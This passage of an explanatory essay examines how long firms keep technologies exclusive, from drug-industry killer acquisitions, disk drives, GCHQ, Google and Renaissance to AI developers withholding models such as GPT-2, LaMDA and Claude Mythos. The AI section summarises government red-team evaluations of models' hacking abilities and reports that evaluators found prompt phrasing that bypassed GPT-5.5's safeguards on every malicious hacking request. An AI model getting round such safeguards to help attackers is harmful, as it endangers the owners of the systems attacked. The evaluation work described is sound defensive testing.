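The researchers followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies for about 25 years, even after projects changed hands. They called a purchased project overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same type of condition in the same way. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than other purchased projects. Before the purchase, companies had developed both groups at about the same rate, so the overlapping projects don't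 seem to have been failing already.

The drop occurred mainly where the buyer had the most to lose from a new drug, because it had few competitors and the patent on its own drug still had a long time to run. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which American companies must notify antitrust authorities, and buyers ended the projects from those deals especially often. This suggests they weren't only weeding out bad drugs.

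Cunningham and colleagues checked other explanations. A buyer that acquires several projects may sensibly keep the best and drop the rest, but the result also held when the acquired company had only one drug. Buyers might have wanted the scientists more than the drug, but only 22% of the inventors went to work for them. The researchers also found no sign that buyers reused the acquired chemistry in their own projects.

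They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their data were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They call this estimate conservative, but even if the true share were twice as high, the great majority of acquisitions would have had some other purpose.

Most of these drugs were still unproven, so ending their development wasn't shelving in the strict sense. Nobody knows how many would have reached patients. The overall effect on the public is also uncertain, because the hope of selling to a large company encourages people to start new drug projects.

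### Why disk-drive makers were slow

In the hard disk industry, competitors were already selling the new technology, so nobody could say it was worthless. Disks shrank through five sizes, from 14 inches in diameter to 2.5, and makers had to build new assembly lines for each. In a draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) found that only about half of the established makers ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

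An established drive maker had reasons both to wait and to hurry. Smaller drives would take sales from its larger ones, but moving first might leave less of the market for newcomers. The change might also cost it less than it cost a newcomer because of its experience, or more because of its size and habits. All these factors affected when it adopted smaller drives, so adoption dates alone can't separate their effects.

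Igami separated the three considerations by modeling the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily customers switched between the two sizes, which determines how many sales of the old drive a firm would lose by launching the new one. Igami then calculated profits for every possible number of firms selling each size, which gives the value of keeping a competitor out. The next step was to find the one-off adoption costs that best explained when real firms had entered, switched or quit. Finally, Igami simulated the industry's history with firms that ignored one of the three considerations at a time.

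In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) concludes that cannibalization explains at least 57% (51% in the draft) of the gap between established makers and newcomers in adopting the new size. Established makers were slow to adopt it even though they had a strong motive to pre-empt newcomers and could do so substantially more cheaply, so those two forces don't explain the rest of the gap.

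This result bears on Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's argument about Xerox, that successful managers fail to recognize opportunities outside their usual business model. If a similar failure had held back the disk-drive makers, Igami's model should have shown a high cost of adoption for established firms, but Igami found the reverse. Some apparent slowness or confusion may therefore be a firm protecting its profits. But the model assumes firms look ahead rationally, so it may miss some kinds of confusion. A smaller disk drive was also much easier for a disk-drive maker to understand than a personal computer was for a copier company.

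The disk-drive industry was fairly competitive, with 178 firms over 23 years, so a firm doesn't need a monopoly to delay a product for fear of cannibalization. The delay also wasn't clearly bad for the public. In the draft, Igami simulated several policies that would have changed the pace of innovation and found it hard to improve on what actually happened. Some policies that restricted competition did slightly better because fewer firms spent money developing the same thing.

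### How common is shelving?

None of these researchers measured the share of working inventions that leading firms shelve. It is almost certainly lower than the 44% of large firms' patents that go unused, since that figure includes inventions that didn't work, cost too much to make or had no customers. Patent data also leave out many new products. In the consumer-goods data, firms that had never applied for a patent introduced 54% of them. A firm that wants to hide an invention may not patent it, and the invention then won't appear in any of these studies.

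The evidence about motive is better. In both the drug and disk-drive studies, firms with an existing product to protect held back more than firms without one. Fear of cannibalization is therefore an ordinary cause of delay, and the Kodak managers who worried about film were not unusual. Their case is exceptional mainly because digital photography became so valuable.

It's much harder to say whether holding back was a mistake. A firm that delays a new product to protect an old one may be earning as much as it can, even if its customers would be better off with the new one. The statistics can't show whether managers suppressed a good invention or sensibly dropped a poor one in the case of any single unused patent. A researcher usually needs the company's internal papers to find out. Clark found them for AT&T's answering machine, but doing the same for thousands of patents would be very difficult.

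## How long can a firm keep a technology to itself?

Shelving a technology protects a firm's profits only until another firm offers the same technology. Kodak had about six years between Sasson's camera and Sony's demonstration of the Mavica. Xerox had roughly a decade between the Alto and Apple's Macintosh of 1984, while AT&T never had magnetic recording to itself. These are famous cases, so they are weak evidence of how long a firm can normally keep a technology to itself.

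### How rivals catch up

Employees can leave and take what they know with them, as the founders of the Xerox spin-offs did, whether or not the firm sells anything. Shelving an invention may even encourage engineers to leave for a firm that will use their work. A firm can pay people to stay and make them sign confidentiality agreements, but in California, where both PARC and Google are based, the courts generally won't enforce a promise not to join a competitor.

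Rivals also learn how a technology works from publications and patents, though the firm has more control over these. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* points out that patent applications become public 18 months after filing, even though only about half of them lead to a patent. A company can reveal its method this way and get no protection. A firm that wants to keep a technology private can choose not to apply, and many seem to have done so. In most industries, American manufacturers relied on secrecy to protect new products much more in the 1990s than in the early 1980s.

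A rival can also buy the product and take it apart, or distil it if it is an AI model. Keeping the product off the market prevents this and also hides the fact that it works. Seeing PARC's windows encouraged Apple's Bill Atkinson because it showed him that they worked.

Courts and regulators can force a firm to license its patents, as they did with AT&T and Xerox. Such an order can cover patents on products the firm never sold, but it doesn't help much with secrets the authorities don't know about. A licence alone may not be enough to copy a technology, which is why AT&T also gave its transistor licensees a course.

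The remaining route is independent invention. Keeping a product off the market reliably blocks only one of these five routes, taking the product apart. Secrecy can limit the others, but a firm can't stop its competitors from doing their own research.

### How soon do competitors find out?

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms about how fast their technical information leaked. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development.

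Competitors that know about a technology still need time and money to copy it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reviews an earlier study, by him and his colleagues, of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the American Northeast. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the time and cost of imitating the other 14. On average, imitating a product took about 70% as long as developing the original and cost about 65% as much. These averages cover a wide range. For about half the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator had taken.

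As a rough example combining these results, suppose a company needs four years to get from its first research to a product. A rival that hears about the project after 15 months and then needs 70% as long, or about 34 months, would be ready in month 49, one month after the original went on sale. The rival would probably need longer than that, because most of the imitators in the study could examine a finished product, and this one would have only rumours to work from.

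Patents often delayed imitators only briefly. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. Practical know-how sometimes protected a product better than a patent did. About one in seven products cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had experience that no patent described. In two cases, the firms thought a patent would have made imitation faster and cheaper by revealing what they were keeping secret.

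Measurements based on citations give longer delays. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the most common lag before one company's scientific papers cited another's was 3.3 years, and 4.8 years for technology. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mansfield, because firms can know about a rival's work long before they publish anything that builds on it.

Over the past century, competitors have also become quicker to enter new markets. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time from the first sale until later competitors began to enter for 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. With only 46 products spread over 100 years, a few slow cases could have greatly raised the early average, but a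 fall that large is hard to dismiss.

However, Agarwal and Gort started counting when a product went on sale. A firm that uses a technology privately has its exclusive period before then, and nobody has a comparable list of technologies that were never sold. Their measure also depends on whether rivals thought the new market was worth entering. Rivals may have been able to make some of the early products years before they did.

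### How often do two teams make the same discovery?

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011), a Stanford law professor, argues that when one team makes a significant invention, at least one other team almost always makes it independently at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents on the same day. A 1922 study lists 148 such cases. Lemley also cites evidence that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who invented the technology independently.

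John Howells and Ron Katznelson published a critique of the article, and Lemley rejected it in *Lemley Responds* (2011). A simpler problem is that the lists of examples, like a list of famous shelved inventions, leave out the counterexamples, because nobody counted the discoveries that only one team made. We can't learn much about timing from the lawsuits either, since an independent inventor may arrive many years after the first.

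Counts that start from a whole field give much lower figures. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a database where biologists deposit protein structures. The database keeps each structure hidden, usually for two to six months, until its discoverers publish. If two teams deposit the same structure before either becomes public, neither can have copied the other's entry. Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of 67,297 projects.

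The same researchers asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to be beaten to publication after submitting a paper. The average answer was 27%, while the real figure was about 3%. If managers overestimate the risk of being beaten as much as these biologists did, they may release some technologies sooner than they need to.

Patent records suggest that exact duplication is rarer still. The US Patent Office used to open an "interference" when independent parties claimed the same invention. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 2.71% of patents were involved in interferences between 1864 and 1901, compared with 0.05% between 1998 and 2014. Changes in patent law and in how lawyers write claims could explain some of the drop, but the wording of 11 million patents also became less similar over time.

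Competitors enter markets faster than they used to, even though separate inventors less often arrive at the same invention. Both can happen because a competitor doesn't need the same invention, only one that customers will accept instead. For example, Canon's electronic camera could threaten Kodak without infringing any Kodak patents.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy puts the chance of somebody else making a typical academic discovery at around 2% to 3% a year. If the original discoverer drops the idea and that chance stays constant, the probability that nobody else finds it within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, the probability is only 12%.

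Ideas that people expect to be important are much closer to the second case. One group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Stein (2021) found that structures that looked more promising drew more competitors and that teams finished them faster. Ideas whose value becomes obvious only later are the most likely to stay undiscovered.

A technology worth hiding is usually valuable, so competitors are probably looking for it or for something similar. But if they don't know that a particular method works, they may put their effort elsewhere. During the Cold War, mathematicians in the United States and the Soviet Union worked partly in isolation, and their interests diverged. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had done a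 lot of work on such problems.

### A simple model of the exclusivity period

The main quantities can be put into one formula. Suppose *n* rivals are working on a technology that one firm already has. Each has the same chance *r* of getting there in any short period, measured per month, and there is a separate rate *k* at which the secret leaks. The chance that the firm is still alone after *t* months is then

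exp(−(*nr* + *k*)*t*)

and the mean exclusivity period is 1/(*nr* + *k*) months.

Suppose, using assumed numbers for illustration, that a firm has four rivals, that each would take 24 months on average to match the firm's technology, and that a leak would take 36 months on average. The combined rate is 4/24 + 1/36, or about 0.194 a month, so the firm can expect to have the technology to itself for 5.1 months, with a 10% chance of keeping it for a year. With only one rival, those figures rise to 14.4 months and 43%.

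| Rivals | Mean exclusivity period | Chance of lasting one year | Chance of lasting two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 months | 43% | 19% |
| 2 | 9.0 months | 26% | 7% |
| 4 | 5.1 months | 10% | 1% |
| 8 | 2.8 months | 1% | under 0.1% |

A firm's period of exclusivity is much shorter than 24 months because it ends when the fastest rival catches up. Even if a typical competitor is two years behind, the firm could lose its exclusivity in a few months.

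Better secrecy doesn't help much when a firm has several rivals. If the firm with four rivals stopped every leak, its mean exclusivity period would rise from 5.1 months to 6. For a firm with one rival, it would rise from 14.4 months to 24.

The formula treats a rival that has worked on the problem for 20 months as no closer to success than one that started yesterday, although real projects usually make progress. If rivals were already close when the firm succeeded, the real period could be shorter than the formula suggests. The formula also assumes that a leak gives a rival the technology immediately, which makes the period too short, because the products Mansfield studied took a long time to imitate.

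More seriously, rivals don't work independently. They read the same papers, hire from the same universities and buy from the same suppliers. When a crucial component becomes cheap, it becomes cheap for all of them. If four rivals used identical methods and always succeeded at the same moment, they would count as one rival, and the mean would go back up to 14.4 months. Partly shared methods would give a mean between 5.1 and 14.4 months, provided each rival still took 24 months on average.

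But shared methods would probably also make every rival faster. If they cut the average time a rival takes to catch up from 24 months to 12, the firm would have the technology to itself for only 9 months, even if four rivals all caught up at the same time.

Some evidence suggests that the independence assumption is wrong in practice. If discoveries happened independently and at a constant rate, the number of teams behind each one would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found many more large groups than that, both in their own collection of influential papers and in three older sets of cases. Their own method is loose, since it treats papers as the same discovery if they displaced the same earlier work, but the older sets show the same pattern. Some problems attract many teams and others attract none, so an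 average rate could be badly wrong for any particular technology.

The formula also covers only one technology, while a leading firm usually keeps improving what it has. Suppose the firm with four rivals makes a new advance every three months, and each stays exclusive for 5.1 months on average. It will then have, on average, about 1.7 advances that nobody else has. It can therefore stay ahead for years without keeping any one advance to itself for long, provided it doesn't slow down and its rivals don't find a shortcut past several advances at once.

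### GCHQ kept its secret longer than its lead

Some organizations have kept technologies secret for decades. One was GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which discovered public-key cryptography before the academics who became famous for it.

Older methods of encryption required the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance, which was a serious burden for any government that had to supply keys to thousands of people. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ showed that encryption was possible in principle without a shared secret key. According to MDWiki's *James H. Ellis*, he got the idea from a wartime paper by someone at Bell Labs. In that scheme, the person receiving a call added random noise to the line and then subtracted it, so an eavesdropper heard the noise but the receiver didn't. The caller needed no key.

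Ellis had no practical way to do this with digital messages. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ published none of it. At Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman announced the general idea in 1976, along with a method very similar to Williamson's. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT developed RSA, which was essentially Cocks's method. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work.

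GCHQ revealed its work on public key cryptography in December 1997, when it put the first of six papers on the internet. The dates of that work rest largely on the agency's own documents, but Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* also says that experts considered the claim valid. GCHQ's director later released two of Ellis's original 1970 papers, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

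GCHQ kept the secret for almost 28 years, but it had Ellis's idea to itself for only about six years, Cocks's method for less than four and Williamson's for about two. After that, anyone could read about them in a library.

British taxpayers funded the mathematicians' unit to supply secure codes to the government and the armed forces, so it didn't need customers and could keep the technology secret. It isn't clear that the government benefited much during the years when nobody else had it. In December 1977, Ellis wrote that the method was now being considered for possible applications, and that many people worried about impostors, who could send you their own key and pretend it was your ally's. By then the academics had caught up. MIT received an American patent on RSA in 1983, and a company founded by RSA's inventors built a business on it.

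### Google's computing systems

Google also kept important technology for its own use, but later disclosed some of it voluntarily. In the early 2000s, it needed to process copies of billions of web pages on thousands of cheap computers, some of which were always breaking down. Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat wrote a system called MapReduce in 2003 to make this easier.

To count how often each word appears on the web, for example, each computer first counts the words in its share of the pages. Other computers then add up the counts for each word. The programmer had to write only these two steps, because MapReduce divided the work, moved the data between computers and repeated any part that failed.

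Dean and Ghemawat described MapReduce in a paper published in December 2004, less than two years after writing the system. Google had already published a description of its file storage system in 2003. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, who were building an open-source search engine, used the papers to write their own versions of both systems. That work became Hadoop, which Yahoo, one of Google's main competitors, adopted and paid to develop from 2006. Google therefore had MapReduce to itself for two or three years.

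Google kept the details of another system, Borg, to itself for much longer. Borg decides which of Google's computers should run which program, so that fewer of them sit idle. Google had used it for about ten years before publishing a full description in a 2015 paper. In that paper, Google estimated that if Borg didn't mix urgent and less urgent work on the same machines, a typical group would need 20% to 30% more machines. Across so many data centres this was a large saving, and Google didn't need outside customers to benefit from it.

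Google kept Borg secret for longer than it had the capability to itself, because staff left. Engineers who had moved from Google to Twitter missed Borg and helped turn Mesos, a project from the University of California, Berkeley, into a replacement. Mesos did much of the same job, though it wasn't a copy, and Twitter was using it several years before the 2015 paper on Borg.

Advertising paid for all of this, bringing in almost all of Google's $3.2 billion revenue in 2004. Google's internal systems made each search cheaper to answer, and selling them would have brought in extra money but helped competitors. Publishing papers about them had a similar drawback, but it probably helped Google recruit engineers, and competitors who read the papers still lacked Google's data centres and advertisers.

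Letting others write the public versions later put Google at a disadvantage. When it began renting out its Bigtable database in 2015, many potential customers already used HBase, an open-source system based on Google's 2006 paper about Bigtable. HBase had set the standard, so Google made Bigtable work with programs written for HBase.

### Renaissance Technologies

The hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies may be the best example of a business staying ahead through secrecy. The mathematician James Simons founded it in 1982, and its Medallion fund has traded since 1988 using statistical patterns that computers find in market prices. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts Medallion's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after. Renaissance publishes very little, so outsiders rely on accounts like Zuckerman's.

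Renaissance makes money by trading on its methods, so it doesn't have to sell them, and selling them would destroy their value. If a pattern suggests that a share will rise tomorrow, traders who buy today push the price up, and once enough of them do, no profit is left. A larger fund's own trades have the same effect, so Renaissance limited the fund to around $5 billion in the early 2000s and about $10 billion later. It stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and had returned nearly all outsiders' money by 2005, because the staff had enough capital of their own.

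This arrangement also discourages people from leaving, because employees who do can lose access to one of the most profitable investments in the world. A few have left anyway, including the researchers Pavel Volfbeyn and Alexander Belopolsky, who joined a competitor, Millennium, in 2003. Renaissance sued, and according to Zuckerman, Millennium eventually agreed to pay $20 million and dismiss both researchers.

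It's impossible to say how long Renaissance has kept any particular method to itself. Other firms hire similar mathematicians and search the same prices, so they have probably found many of the same patterns. But Medallion depends on many discoveries. Its researchers all contribute to a single trading system and keep adding new patterns as old ones stop working, so someone who leaves with a few good ideas still lacks the rest.

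Since 2005, Renaissance has offered outside investors separate funds that trade more slowly and can hold far more money than Medallion. These funds have done much worse. In 2020, Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while the largest fund open to outsiders lost about 19%.

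## What happened when AI developers held models back?

AI developers have held models back since at least 2019. Where outsiders could compare a withheld model with a rival's, the rival had usually caught up within months. The table lists the main cases. The dates in the last column are rough, because a match sometimes means a similar test score and sometimes only a comparable product that the public could use.

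| Model and developer | Held back | Stated reason | Who had access | When a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February to November 2019 | Misuse, such as fake news | Anyone, but only to smaller versions | August 2019 |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 to March 2023 | Wrong or offensive answers | Google staff, then a small public trial from August 2022 | November 2022 (ChatGPT) |
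| First Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Avoiding a faster AI race | Anthropic staff, later some testers | November 2022 at the latest (ChatGPT) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | From 7 April 2026 | Hacking ability | More than 40 organizations | 30 April 2026 on early tests (GPT-5.5), but a later version of Mythos was ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | US export controls | Nobody, while access was suspended | June 2026, on one hacking test (GPT-5.5-Cyber) |
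| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Disclosed 14 August 2026 | Exploratory model, not meant for release | Anthropic staff | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | August to 3 September 2026 | Possibly critical hacking ability | No public access | Unknown |

### GPT-2, LaMDA and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because people might use it to produce fake news. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI switched to a staged release in May, publishing successively larger versions, and released the full model in November, after the feared harms had not appeared.

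In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a copy of the full model that was about the same size, which they trained with roughly $50,000 worth of donated computing. They followed OpenAI's description of its method rather than inventing it independently. OpenAI had the model to itself for about six months, then withheld it for nearly three more while anyone could download the copy. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said at the time that the staged release wasn't very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent.

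Google held back for longer and lost more. It announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 and let its employees talk to it, but did not offer the public a chatbot. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google opened Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, in March 2023, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release and 22 months after announcing LaMDA. In 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire the two engineers.

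Google's leaders have given slightly different explanations for the delay. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said Google had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers. In October 2025 Pichai told a conference audience that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, but that it was not yet good enough for people to accept from Google. Two months later at Stanford, Sergey Brin, one of the founders, said more bluntly that Google had messed up by investing too little in the technology, and had been too scared to release a chatbot because chatbots say dumb things.

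Both men were speaking after Google had recovered, which makes an old mistake easier to admit. But the fear had some basis. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The loss was partly a result of waiting, because investors already worried that Google had fallen behind.

Anthropic held back its first Claude model for a different reason. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI, so it used the model, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

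Anthropic may never have been the only company with that technology. By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-4, in house. Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the race for a while, because a product, ChatGPT, set off the rush of investment. But the delay lasted only until another company with a similar model released it.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that more than 40 organizations would use it to check their own code and open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

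To attack software through a flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, code that uses it to do something the owner never allowed. Mythos Preview stood out most at writing exploits. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, The Decoder reports. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in many test scores, including on tests unrelated to hacking. On problems from that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the score rose from 42.3% to 97.6%.

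Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months. That estimate looked too long even that day, because the same Axios story reported that OpenAI was finalizing a comparable model, which it would offer to a small set of companies.

### Did OpenAI catch up in three weeks?

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. AISI is a government body that tests leading models, often before their release. It had run two kinds of test on both models.

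The first consists of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. AISI has 95 of these at four levels of difficulty. The hardest, "expert" tasks include writing exploits for memory flaws, attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malware. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at this level and Mythos Preview in 68.6%. The next best models scored 52.4% and 48.6%.

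The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The model starts without a password and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, stealing credentials along the way, to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model had finished it.

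Neither difference means much. The 2.8-point gap on the expert tasks is within AISI's margin of error. All four published percentages fit 21 tasks with five attempts each, or 105 attempts per model. If that is how AISI got them, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos 72 times. Even if every attempt were independent, chance alone would typically move the difference between two such scores by about six points. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published earlier in April, had put Mythos at 73%, so Mythos's reported score had shifted by more than the gap between the two models.

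Ten attempts at the network attack are even less informative. Two models that each had a 25% chance of finishing any given attempt would get different scores about four times in five. The average number of completed steps is a better measure because it includes progress in unfinished attempts. Both models averaged around 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI also warned that its simulated networks had no defenders, no monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos could take over a small, poorly protected network once it was inside, but the tests did not show whether it could do the same to a well-defended one.

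AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved partway through development. The apparent tie ended when Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

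These samples are small too. Two equally good models would show a gap as wide as 6 to 3 about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint was ahead on both simulations, and other tests gave similar results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

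"Seven months ahead of trend" means that Mythos arrived seven months earlier than expected from past progress, not that rivals needed seven months to catch up. The two central estimates imply that OpenAI was about four months behind on this index, but the intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

Epoch AI also explains why the two models seemed tied. The comparison on 30 April tested GPT-5.5 against an older, weaker version of Mythos than the one organizations in Project Glasswing had been using since 7 April. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models. On AISI's six longest capture-the-flag tasks, for instance, the newer Mythos succeeded in every attempt at all six, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five.

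OpenAI therefore hadn't fully caught up in three weeks, at least in writing exploits, but it had come close enough to erase much of the head start Anthropic wanted to give defenders. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* pointed out that neither company gave everyone access to its model's full hacking ability. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and offered a less restricted version to vetted defenders. But in six hours, AISI's researchers found a way of phrasing prompts that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked.

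It is less certain that Mythos was exceptional at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 major organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI cautions that Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already run other AI tools over their code. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

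### How the public got Mythos, lost it and got it back

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after restricting Mythos Preview. It offered separate Mythos and Fable versions, as it does now. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, while the public version, Claude Fable 5, passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also passed on some requests that looked like attempts at distillation, which made it harder to copy.

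The public therefore gained most of the new model's abilities but not its hacking skill. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8. On one test of complete attacks, which Epoch AI includes in its index, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of the runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%.

Anthropic later relaxed part of the restriction on hacking, one task at a time, so the restriction has no single end date. Since 1 September, a newer version, Fable 5.1, has let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Business customers can also use a security product that runs on the unrestricted model, Mythos 5.1, but they don't get direct access to the model.

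On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the models. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the models' documentation, records that Anthropic suspended access to both after an export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates their return to 1 July, so the suspension lasted 19 days.

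While Anthropic was still fighting the controls, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI considers CyberGym too easy to separate the best models, so these scores prove little. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* could not establish why the government had allowed one release and blocked the other. If the aim was to keep this level of hacking ability away from foreigners, the controls were incomplete, because they covered only one of the companies that had it. At the time, OpenAI was expanding its security partnerships in Australia, Japan, South Korea and several European countries.

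The government later asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI complied.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model makes the technology available to everyone, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw it. If OpenAI and Anthropic match each other's models, both companies can still restrict access.

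AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this gap in the summer of 2026. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June. It did about as well on the capture-the-flag tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the simulated network attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models could also be far cheaper to run. One long attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, though it was also weaker.

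If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against that prediction. Its measurements showed open-weight models catching up with closed models released up to February, before the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI had not measured how long it takes to match a jump of that size.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that open-weight models would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos, reaching its level between March and June 2027. This assumes that they stay four to seven months behind the old trend and that Mythos was seven months ahead of it. The dates are very uncertain because Mythos may have been anywhere from three to 13 months ahead. Open-weight developers could also catch up sooner by copying whatever made the jump possible, or through distillation.

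### Has a public model passed Model 2?

Anthropic disclosed its internal-only model, Model 2, in its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. The report covers events up to 15 July, so Model 2 was in use by then. The company said Model 2 was a noticeable improvement over Mythos 5, but a smaller one than Mythos Preview was over Opus 4.6.

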